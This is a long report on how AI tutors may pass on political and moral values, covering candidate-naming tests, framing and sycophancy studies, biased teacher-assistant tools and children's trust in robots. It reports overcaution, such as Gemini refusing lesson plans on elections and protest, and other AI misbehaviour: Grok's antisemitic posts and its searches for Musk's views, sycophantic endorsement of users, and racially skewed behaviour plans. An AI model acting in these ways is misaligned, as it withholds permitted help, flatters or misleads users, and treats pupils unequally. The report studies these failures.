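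The most lopsided results came from a test just before the 2026 midterms. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. Each model refused in more than a fifth of its answers.

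Convovo then turned off the search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so it's hard to say which mattered. But Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* also traces the slant to the sources and topics that the models selected. If that is right, a tutor restricted to course files, like the German programming tutor, would lose much of the slant, while one that searches the web would keep it.

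The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer Convovo's question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the study had tested the developer interface and did not reflect how people experience ChatGPT. That defence is fair for ChatGPT but weak for tutors, because vendors build them through the developer interface. No sensible vendor would tell a tutor to name a candidate, but Parikh worries that the same leanings could surface in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

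Grok shows how much the choice of test matters. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, by the third researcher on the study of perceived slant, reports that Americans rated Grok's answers the most left-wing of any model's. Other tests gave quite different results:

| Test | Version of Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' ratings of answers (Free Systems) | Released by late summer 2025 | Most left-leaning of all the models |
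| Paired prompts (Anthropic) | Grok 4 | 96% even-handed |
| Voter survey questions (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Several | Most conservative company's models on average, but still on the Democratic side |
| Answers of up to 30 words (The Decoder) | Grok 4.3 | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but left-leaning ones still more common |
| Naming a candidate after a web search (林) | Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% of major-party choices |

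There may have been a shift to the right, but both the version and the test change from row to row, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from each. A vendor that says its tutor's model "passed a bias test" has told a school very little unless it names the test, the version and the system prompt.

Nearly all of this research concerns American politics in English, which is a serious gap for countries such as El Salvador or Estonia. Support for publicly funded healthcare counts as liberal in an American survey but would hardly distinguish one Danish party from another. OpenAI says early results suggest that the five kinds of bias it measures take a similar form in other regions. Anthropic didn't test political questions outside the United States. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Gemini, the French Mistral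 and the Chinese Qwen. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

### Preferences about education itself

Even a maths tutor that never mentions an election has to take a position on how to teach. Autenrieth turned each of the 48 principles from his German expert panel into three short classroom scenarios, one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. In one scenario the AI shows several examples and asks "What do you notice?", and in another it explains the rule completely before setting exercises. He then showed GPT-5.1 every possible pair of the 144 scenarios and asked which it would prefer. He repeated each pair ten times, five in each order, for a total of 102,960 questions.

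To turn the choices into a ranking, Autenrieth gave each scenario a score with an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability that the model picks scenario x over scenario y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a wide gap gives nearly 100%. The fitted scores correctly predicted GPT-5.1's usual choice in 92.79% of the pairs.

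Its choices also formed a circle (A preferred to B, B to C and C to A) in only 22 of 10,000 sets of three scenarios, or 0.22%, whereas random choices would do so about 25% of the time. Autenrieth takes this as evidence of a highly coherent value system, but the design makes coherence rather easy. A model that only sorted the scenarios into good, neutral and bad, and chose randomly within each group, would avoid circles about 97% of the time.

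GPT-5.1's choices are more informative. The scenario with the highest score was an AI that adapts automatically for pupils with impaired sight (+6.62), and the one with the lowest presented Western culture as superior (−9.65). Classifying pupils by performance also scored very low (−6.33). The experts would mostly have approved, since none of them ranked an achievement-oriented AI first, but a ministry that judges its schools by exam results might not.

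GPT-5.1 also had clear preferences where the experts were divided. It chose scenarios about emotions more often than those on any other theme, although the experts had reached no consensus on any principle in that theme. It strongly rejected giving false balance to both sides of a question (−6.28) and favoured indicating what scientists agree on (+5.15), while the experts had split over whether an AI should transmit values or stay neutral.

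This test comes closer than the others to a tutor's work, but Autenrieth tested only one model, in German, with no tutoring instructions. A preference for letting pupils discover patterns may disappear once a vendor instructs the model to explain the rule first.

### Grok in July 2025

Editing a chatbot's instructions can change its answers overnight. On 8 July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed Grok's answers moving to the right after xAI edited its system prompt. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The same day, Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler".

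xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames an update to the software around the account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours. In term time, that would have covered a whole school day in California.

xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce whatever the user or the thread had already said, including hate speech.

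Only the line about political correctness looks dangerous. The other two could appear in almost any friendly tutor's prompt. The Eedi template also set a tone, and few readers would have seen that as an instruction about values. xAI was defending itself, but its account suggests that a vendor can accidentally change a model's moral behaviour while trying to make it livelier.

The New York Times tested deliberate edits to system prompts more systematically. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under successive earlier versions of its prompt. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social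 issues such as abortion, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports. A prompt can shift a model's political leanings, though perhaps not in the way its writer intended.

xAI removed the old instructions, rebuilt the system and began publishing the new system prompt. Within days it had to edit the prompt again. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it had been searching for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, so as to match the company's view, according to the explanation from xAI that Willison (2025) quotes. The company added a line requiring independent analysis, and said that a fix to the model itself was on the way, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) reported.

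Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. Musk and X later promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" option, according to Fox News.

Publishing the prompt lets a school or parent see what xAI has told the model, but only if the published text is complete. In October 2026, Convovo's researchers noticed that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions that users could not see, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

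## How a tutor's values appear in ordinary lessons

Pupils mostly ask a tutor for help with essays and worksheets, so a model's political lean matters to a school only if it affects that help. There is some evidence that it does. Adults who read a chatbot's ordinary history summaries ended up with slightly more liberal opinions than adults who read Wikipedia. AI lesson materials also have slants that a political questionnaire given to the model would not have predicted. For example, one lesson told the history of colonial California mainly from the Spanish side.

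### Two replies about the voting age

This example is an invented illustration. An American 13-year-old has to write an essay on whether her country should lower the voting age to 16, and she asks her tutor how to start. It might reply:

> You could start with fairness (a). Many 16-year-olds have jobs and pay tax, but they can't vote on how the government spends it (b). Austria has trusted 16-year-olds to vote in national elections since 2007 (c). Some people still worry that teenagers aren't mature enough (d). How would you answer them (e)?

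Or it might reply:

> Good topic! You could start with readiness (a). The law doesn't let 16-year-olds serve on a jury, and it doesn't hold them to most contracts they sign (b). Most countries, including the United States, keep the voting age at 18 (c). Some campaigners want to lower it because many 16-year-olds work and pay tax (d). How would you answer them (e)?

Both replies are accurate and useful, and both mention the other side. The letters mark where the tutor had to make a choice that involves values.

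| Mark | What the tutor chose | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The value to start from | Fairness | Readiness |
| b | Facts about 16-year-olds | Burdens they already carry | Responsibilities the law withholds |
| c | The precedent, and the verb | One country that changed; "trusted" | The many that have not; "keep" |
| d | How to describe the other side | People who "still worry" | "Campaigners" |
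| e | Whom the pupil should rebut | Opponents of the change | Supporters of the change |

Marks (b) and (c) are mostly choices about which facts a tutor includes, leaves out or puts first. "Trusted" and "still worry" are framing, which means wording that adds a judgement to the information. Mark (d) also affects which side seems mainstream. The first reply makes opponents sound behind the times, and the second makes supporters sound like a pressure group.

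Calling one side of a debate mainstream is sometimes accurate. Most countries set the voting age at 18, and a pupil writing an essay on the voting age ought to know that. But a 13-year-old may not notice that this fact doesn't settle what the age should be.

A teacher who read either reply would have little reason to object, since a tutor has to start somewhere. The problem arises if nearly every pupil who asks gets the first one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses paired prompts to look for patterns like this. Its grading checklist covers what information a reply includes, excludes or prioritises, and one of its scores is for bias so slight that only careful reading reveals it.

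A tutor can do better than either reply by offering fairness and readiness together and asking the pupil which matters more to her. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) had 7,434 people rate AI answers on 20 controversial American issues and found that answers could win high approval from both sides even where the sides disagreed strongly.

### Whether framing changes readers' opinions

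In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect what readers think. They randomly assigned 1,912 American adults to read about two historical events in one of four versions. One version came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one.

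For the default summaries, the researchers told the model to act as a "historian and teacher", which is close to what a vendor might write for a history tutor. For the slanted summaries, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate.

One event was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of protests in 1968 in which students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores across the two events.

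| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default text therefore moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal text, a difference of only 0.10 points. This matters for schools because a vendor could produce the smaller shift without meaning to. Still, an average change of 0.10 is small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. Shu and colleagues describe it as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound bigger than it is because 3.47 and 3.57 happen to fall on either side of the halfway point between those two labels.

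The default result is also rather fragile. When the researchers looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default text had no significant effect on any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical analysis provided moderate evidence of no effect within the groups. The deliberately liberal text shifted all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative text had a significant effect only on conservative readers.

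Wikipedia is only a benchmark here, and someone who thinks it leans right could see the default result as a correction. But Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, even without being told to act as a historian and teacher.

In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said the effect probably depended on the events being unfamiliar. He would have expected no change from summaries of the September 11 attacks, about which most adults have firm views. Most of history is about as unfamiliar to a 12-year-old as the Seattle strike, so pupils could be easier to influence than these adults were, though that is a guess until someone runs the experiment in a school. The participants gave their opinions straight after reading, and Karell said more research was needed to find out whether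 such effects build up over many uses.

A model can also reduce bias in what it summarises. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles were generally less biased than the articles. In Microsoft's Edge browser, 53% of right-leaning articles got a more neutral summary, compared with 28% in Google's Chrome and 19% in Comet. But the summaries toned down pro-Republican stances more often than anti-Republican ones. A pupil who pastes in a partisan article may therefore get back a more balanced version, but if the pupil asks an open question, the answer depends on which facts the model selects.

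### Gaps and refusals in civics lessons

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for lesson plans on the 53 topics in the Massachusetts civics curriculum for eighth grade (age about 13). They kept the prompts short and broad because most of the ten history teachers they consulted said they would write equally broad ones. The chatbots produced 310 plans containing 2,230 activities.

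Of those activities, 94% had no specific content on civil rights, voting rights or the experiences of marginalised groups. For a lesson on the American Revolution, ChatGPT suggested extracts from the Declaration of Independence and Thomas Paine, but nothing by the women or Black writers of the period.

The model whose history summaries made readers slightly more liberal also wrote lesson plans that reviewers criticised for leaving out minorities. These findings are compatible, because a model can describe a strike sympathetically when asked about it and still default to the most familiar names when the prompt doesn't specify any. Trust and colleagues' standard is itself a value judgement, and a reviewer who cared most about religion in the founders' lives would have found different omissions. Either way, a school can't tell which facts a tutor will select by looking at its model's answers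 to a voter survey.

A tutor also conveys values when it refuses a topic, because the refusal suggests that pupils shouldn't raise it. Gemini produced no plans for seven of the 53 topics, including elections and political protest. It replied that it couldn't help with elections and political figures "right now" and suggested a Google search. Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections that year out of caution. A blanket refusal like this favours no party, but a civics tutor that explains the courts but won't explain protest still gives a lopsided picture of citizenship. Uneven refusals would be worse, for example if a tutor helped one pupil argue for banning hunting but declined to help her classmate defend hunting. Pupils are more likely to notice a refusal than a fact the tutor left out.

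### Marking and role-play

Praise and marks show pupils which arguments win approval. Suppose two pupils write equally good essays on whether schools should require community service. One argues that everyone owes something to their neighbours, and the tutor calls this a powerful point. The other argues that forced generosity isn't generosity, and the tutor asks whether he has considered the people he could help. Neither comment is wrong, but over a year of essays both pupils may learn which views the tutor tends to praise.

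*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) studied a related problem using 600 persuasive essays by middle-school pupils on this question and one about a landform on Mars. Language models wrote feedback on each essay several times, with prompts that differed only in whether and how they described the pupil, which isolated the effect of the description. Researchers could use the same method to test for political favouritism by reversing an essay's conclusion while keeping its quality constant.

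In role-play, a tutor speaks as someone else, often a historical figure. A pupil might interview a simulated mill owner from the 1830s about the children who work for him. The model has to invent his feelings, and the pupil will see the period differently if he is ashamed than if he is proud of the wages he pays. The pupil may also attribute any objectionable opinion to the character, which makes it harder for her to recognise the model's own framing.

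### Agreement with the pupil

A sycophantic tutor endorses the pupil's own views, which can look like the same problem when those views are contested. England's standards for AI products in schools rule out sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports that general chatbots are often sycophantic.

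Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and found that the models told users they had acted rightly 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

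They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version that endorsed their actions and half got one that didn't. Afterwards, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, a difference of roughly one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict.

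The study compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one but had no neutral version, so some of the difference in these figures may come from criticism making people humbler rather than agreement making them surer. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral version was hard to construct because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Participants rated the agreeable chatbot as more trustworthy, and many called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Telling them that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust but did not weaken the advice's effect on their judgement. Labelling a tutor as software might therefore do little to reduce the influence of a sycophantic one.

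A tutor that agrees with every pupil can make opinions in a class more varied. In a class of 20, half the pupils might rate school uniforms 2 on a five-point scale and the other half 4. A tutor with a lean that moves everyone up by 0.1 raises the class average from 3 to 3.1 and leaves the gap between the two groups at 2 points. A tutor that agrees with everyone might push one group down to 1.9 and the other up to 4.1, which keeps the average at 3 but widens the gap to 2.2 points. This is slightly reassuring for anyone who fears that one company's model will make a generation of children think alike, but it is not good for classroom discussion.

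The two effects could also combine, though the experiments did not test this. When a pupil has no opinion on a subject, the tutor has nothing to agree with, so the model's own lean is more likely to shape its answers. If she has come to trust the tutor because it agreed with her on other subjects, she may accept that lean more readily.

A tutor may also reinforce views that a pupil picked up from worse sources than family. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined Gemini K–12, the version of Google's chatbot for schools, and found that in long conversations it would go along with ideologies it rejected in short ones. In one test, which used a middle-school scenario, it gave advice in the style of Andrew Tate, an influencer known for his misogyny. The assessment also found that the chatbot handled obvious stereotypes well when a question stated them openly.

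Teachers may be leaving more of these subjects to chatbots. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery* (Sparks, 2026) cites a 2024 national survey in which nearly a third of American teachers said they had changed their teaching or skipped topics to avoid controversy. Some teenagers then see AI as a safer place to explore those topics. A third-grade teacher in New York told Sparks that pupils who used chatbots for emotional support had become less willing to sort out problems with each other. This is one teacher's impression, but it fits what the experiments found in adults.

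### The tutor's manner

A pupil who argues with a tutor every week also sees how it argues. It may concede a good point and say what evidence would change its answer, or it may just give the answer. In the *Science* study, the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's perspective. A pupil could pick up the habit of overlooking other people's perspectives even if the tutor never influenced her opinion on any question, and the effect would be the same for pupils on both sides of the uniform debate.

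*SafeTutors* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI tutors, lists presenting the tutor as unquestionably correct and distorting history or ethics as separate risks. The first resembles what Common Sense Media found in Gemini K–12, which used a confident, authoritative tone when giving grades that did not match the rubric.

Trust and colleagues classified 45% of the activities in the civics plans as remembering facts and only 10% as analysing, evaluating or creating. Gemini put about half of its more demanding tasks into homework or extension activities. Students who followed such plans all year could easily come to see politics as a list of institutions to memorise, and arguing about it as optional.

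### Slants in materials for teachers

Some of the clearest test cases come from tools that teachers use to prepare lessons. Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four of these AI teacher assistants: Google's Gemini in Classroom, Khanmigo's assistant for teachers, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated the category a moderate risk and called the tools "invisible influencers" because their material can affect what pupils learn without teachers or pupils noticing. The assessors judged the tools' output but did not measure whether any pupil's views changed.

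CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants* describes a test of how Khanmigo and MagicSchool responded to the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. Neither tool pointed out that the claim was false, and both suggested lessons linking economic conditions to Haitians' survival strategies and food insecurity. The tools seem to have accepted the premise and built sympathetic lessons on it. These lessons sounded compassionate but rested on a slur, which makes them hard to place on a left–right scale.

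In another test, the assessors asked Gemini and MagicSchool for plans to manage a pupil's behaviour. They gave both tools the same description of a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white children and 50 times with names they associate with Black children. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that Gemini's plan for "Annie" stressed calm, non-escalating responses, while its plan for "Lakeesha" included "immediate" responses to aggression. Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the bias, though Google switched off its shortcut for such plans while it did more testing.

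In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said the plans for Black-coded names had looked "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. He saw the differences only when he compared the two whole sets. Teachers don't normally make such comparisons, and pupils using a tutor can't make them. Some tutors, including the one in the Eedi trial, also receive the pupil's first name, which is the information that caused the differences here.

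In later tests of Gemini K–12, assessors found subtler biases. When they asked for fifth-grade fraction problems with an African context, it set all of them in villages. Its lesson on the California missions told the story mostly from the Spanish colonisers' perspective and gave too little attention to Indigenous people's experiences. A teacher who knows the subject can fix either problem in a few minutes, but a pupil who asks a tutor for the same help gets the material without a teacher checking it first, and may have no other account to compare it with.

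## How far children trust what machines tell them

A slanted lesson can change a pupil's views only if she takes it seriously. Children take machines seriously on matters of fact, especially machines that have been right before, and some will give up a correct answer when a robot contradicts them. Experiments on moral questions have given less clear results. Researchers did most of this work with small talking robots, often with children too young to type, so the results may not fully apply to a tutor that a 12-year-old reads on a screen.

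### How a selective-trust experiment works

Selective trust is children's practice of choosing whom to believe based on cues such as past accuracy. Stower, Kappas and Sommer tested it online with 111 children aged three to six. Each child first watched videos of a person and a robot naming familiar objects. Depending on the group, either both named every object correctly or one repeatedly got the names wrong. Because the children already knew the names, they could judge how accurate each informant was.

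The child then saw an unfamiliar object and chose whether to ask the person or the robot about it. The two gave it different made-up names, and the child said which name she thought was right. She had no way of knowing, so her answer showed whom she believed.

The children mostly believed whichever informant had the better record. When both had perfect records, they leaned towards the robot. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports that they also tended to prefer the robot as a teacher, as a friend and as someone to tell a secret to. Some of this may be due to the novelty of seeing a robot in a video, which a tutor would no longer have by its third term.

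Young children tend to trust a machine that has been accurate, even if it doesn't look human. In an experiment by Baumann and colleagues, reported in The New Daily (2023), a woman gave familiar objects silly names while a robot named them correctly. The five-year-olds then tended to follow the robot when naming new objects. They did the same when the researchers replaced the humanoid robot, Nao, with a small truck-shaped one called Cozmo. Danovitch and colleagues found that young children also relied on a previously accurate computer for both object names and unfamiliar facts.

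Most of these experiments use the names of objects, which are easier than much of what a tutor teaches. In an experiment with 107 Chinese children aged four to six, a robot and a woman also disagreed about physical science (for example, whether an unfamiliar object would float), living things and mathematics. When the robot had the better record, children accepted its answer 87% of the time on names but 71% to 75% on the other subjects. When the woman had the better record, they accepted the robot's answer 36% of the time on physical science, compared with 23% on names. The track record mattered in every subject, but less when the question was harder.

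### Whether younger children trust machines more

Experiments differ on whether children trust machines more or less as they grow up. In the study by Stower and colleagues, younger children tended to favour the robot, while older children increasingly preferred the human. *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025) reviews other research that found the reverse over a wider age range, with three-year-olds trusting humans more and seven-year-olds trusting robots more. The tasks differed, so the two results may not conflict, but together they show that trust in machines doesn't simply rise or fall with age.

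Age has a clearer effect on how children treat mistakes. In Li and Yow's (2024) *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*, 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans* reports that the younger children were more willing to accept new names from an inaccurate human than from an inaccurate robot, while the older ones distrusted both.

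In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner. The partner gave a series of correct answers, then a series of wrong ones. The children were more sceptical of the inaccurate robot than the adults were.

So children are not simply gullible about machines, but a modern tutor gives them few reasons for scepticism. Factual errors were so rare in the Eedi trial that a pupil could work with such a tutor all year without seeing one. These experiments imply that she would have good grounds to trust it about mathematics. The important question for value transmission is whether she would then trust it about anything else.

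### Three robots and a line

Conformity means changing one's answer to match other people's, either to be right (informational conformity) or to fit in (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students said which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students gave the actors' answer in 32% of these trials, although the right answer was easy to see.

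Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the actors with robots. They tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England. Twenty-one children judged the lines alone, and 22 did so at a table with three Nao robots, each 58 cm tall. The experimenter told the children it was an eye test. The robots answered aloud before the child, and a robot sometimes turned to look at the child after answering. The robots gave the right answer in six of the 18 rounds, and in the other 12, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong one.

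On the critical trials, the children with robots were less accurate than the children who worked alone (p = .002, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the robots had no effect). The two groups did about equally well when the robots were right, so the robots probably weren't just distracting the children.

The study's best-known figure, 74%, is easy to misread as the share of children who conformed. It is actually the share of the *wrong answers* on critical trials that matched the robots' answer. Two of the three lines were wrong each time, so a child who made random mistakes would have matched the robots half the time anyway. The paper compares 74% with 50% using a chi-squared test, and the value it reports makes it possible to work out the underlying counts. If 48 wrong answers matched the robots and 17 did not, then

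$$\chi^2 = \frac{(48-17)^2}{48+17} = 14.785$$

which is exactly the published value. The 22 children gave 264 answers on critical trials between them. They were therefore right about 75% of the time, and gave the robots' wrong answer about 18% of the time. The paper's regression results imply that the children who worked alone were right somewhere between 80% and 90% of the time. Some of the 48 matching answers were probably ordinary mistakes that would have happened without any robots, so the robots' real influence was smaller than 18%.

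That is a modest effect, but Vollmer and colleagues found none in the 60 adults they also tested, who conformed to three human actors but not to three robots. They had no group of children with human actors, because it is hard to get several children to play their parts convincingly. The experiment therefore can't show whether robots sway a child more or less than classmates would. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots in and treated them as participants. A tutor provided by a school would gain authority from adults in the same way.

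Pusceddu and colleagues got a very different result when the children outnumbered the robot. They had 72 Italian pupils aged nine to 14 play a miming game in groups of four, each led by a Nao robot. The robot mimed some actions oddly, such as tilting like a gliding plane for "fly", where most people would flap their arms. The pupils tended to ignore the odd mimes and copy one another. They were more likely to copy the robot if the classmates who usually moved first did so. These pupils had already learned to program the robot, which may have made it less impressive to them, and miming is very different from forming an opinion.

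A pupil alone with a tutor has no classmates to copy, which may make the tutor more influential than a robot in front of a class. On the other hand, Vollmer and colleagues point out that people in Asch's experiments resisted the group better when they wrote their answers privately. A pupil typing her answers doesn't have to speak in front of a group either, so she may find it easier to disagree with the tutor.

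### A wrong answer, well defended

The robots in Plymouth only stated their answers, but a tutor can also argue. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, tested this with 22 pupils from one upper secondary class in Sweden, whose average age was 16.5. Each pupil worked through a geometry problem with a Furhat robot, a talking head with a projected face. The last part depended on a theorem the class had recently studied, which made angle Y twice as large as angle a. All 22 pupils showed they knew how to get the right answer, 21 of them before the robot disagreed. The robot claimed that Y was four times as large as a.

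If the pupil objected, the robot could give up to six arguments. One was the plausible but wrong claim that the solution had to include a third angle, b. Others were hardly arguments, such as "I remember, Y is four times angle a." At the end, the robot asked the pupil to choose between its solution and her own.

Three pupils accepted the robot's answer straight away, another 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight did not accept it. Pupils counted as accepting the answer only if they agreed with the robot before the final choice and then confirmed it.

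Fourteen of the 22 pupils gave up an answer they had just justified, but the study had no comparison group. No pupil heard the same arguments from a classmate or read them on a screen, so the study can't show how much the robot itself contributed. An experimenter in the room, not a language model, secretly chose the robot's lines from a script, which kept its wrong answer consistent and its replies fluent.

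Some pupils may have agreed with the robot without believing it. They had volunteered to spend time with it after class, nothing depended on the answer, and giving in was the quickest way to finish. Three of them said afterwards that there had been no disagreement. The pupils who changed their minds during the debate rated the robot's mathematical knowledge more highly right after it. About ten minutes later their trust had fallen back, though the question was slightly different and nobody had yet told them that the robot was wrong. González-Oliveras and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of lasting changes in belief.

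The pupils who resisted the robot tended to think of themselves as good at mathematics, averaging 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for those it persuaded. They also used AI much less. On a rough scale where 1 meant frequent use of OpenAI's GPT, resisters averaged 0.13 and persuaded pupils 0.73. Pupils who find mathematics difficult may both use chatbots more and give in sooner, so this difference does not show that using chatbots weakens resistance. With 19 pupils in the comparison, nearly all of them boys, González-Oliveras and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses for larger studies.

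The questions in both experiments had right answers that the child could have defended. A pupil can't prove her answer to a contested question, which might make her easier to persuade. But she may also have argued about the question with her family, and she is likely to care more about the answer than she would about an angle in a geometry problem.

### Trust on facts and trust on right and wrong

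A child may believe someone about dinosaurs without wanting their advice on whether to tell on a friend. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies that looked for this distinction in 287 American children aged six to nine. The children saw robots that differed only in colour and heard each described as having different abilities. The "Mind" robot could remember things and make choices. The "Heart" robot could feel happy or sad and knew "what's nice and what's mean". The "Body" robot could get hungry and tired.

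In the last study, 48 children heard the robots give different names for unfamiliar objects. From about age seven and a half, children believed the Mind robot over the Heart robot, and this preference grew with age. Another 48 children heard that the robots had each given a different number of stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's example they would follow. They showed no preference between Mind and Heart at any age, even though children in the earlier studies had rated the Heart robot the nicest.

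This suggests that children trust a machine that seems clever more on facts, but not on how to treat people. The evidence is weak, though, because the children never learned how much any of the robots had given away, so they had little to base a choice on, and the researchers did not check that children in this study had understood the descriptions. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi also cite earlier work by Danovitch and Keil, who found that children preferred moral advisers capable of emotion to intelligent ones.

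If children treat tutors the same way, they would not see a tutor as a moral authority just because it is always right about fractions. This is probably the best reason to doubt the fourth link. But vendors build tutors to be more than clever. The Eedi prompt asked for a friendly tone, and a tutor that remembers a pupil's name and sounds pleased when she succeeds may seem to have feelings as well as intelligence. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi themselves suggest that robots with emotions could influence children's moral development.

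Children can also pick up behaviour from a machine without asking its advice. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021), Peter, Kühne and Barco had 61 children aged eight to 10 play a game against a computer, taking turns with a robot. After each of the four rounds, the child and the robot could give away stickers. The robot was generous with some children's groups and gave little in others, and children with the generous robot gave away more stickers. By the last round, the robot no longer affected whether children gave any stickers, but its effect on how many they gave was clearest in that round.

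The generous robot also raised children's estimates of how many *other* children share. This finding may apply to tutors better than the one about stickers. A typed tutor can't give stickers away in front of a pupil, but it can easily suggest what most people think, as the two invented replies about the voting age did by making one side sound mainstream. A tutor's passing remarks about "most people" might also change a child's idea of what other children do.

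The experiment measured behaviour within a single game, so it shows imitation but not a lasting change in values. Few parents would object to the result, but children would presumably imitate a mean robot in the same way.

### Children who use and build chatbots

In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) describe a text-based chatbot they built on an early OpenAI model. It answered questions only about astronomy, dinosaurs and shoes. In spring 2023, 63 pupils at an American public school, some in first grade and the rest in grades six to eight, used it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Most trusted it, and they described it as "smart" and "knowledgeable".

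Some pupils tested the chatbot before trusting it. One seventh-grader asked it how big a T. rex was and which dinosaurs could fly, although she already knew the answers, and decided to rely on it once it had answered correctly. Her test resembled a selective-trust experiment. The study had no comparison group, and the university students who stood by to help may have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy.

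Her method is sensible for dinosaurs, but it can't show whether a tutor gives a fair account of a strike or a war, because she would already need to know what a fair account looks like. A pupil who relies on the method could have good reason to trust the tutor's facts and, without noticing, also come to trust its choice of which facts to include.

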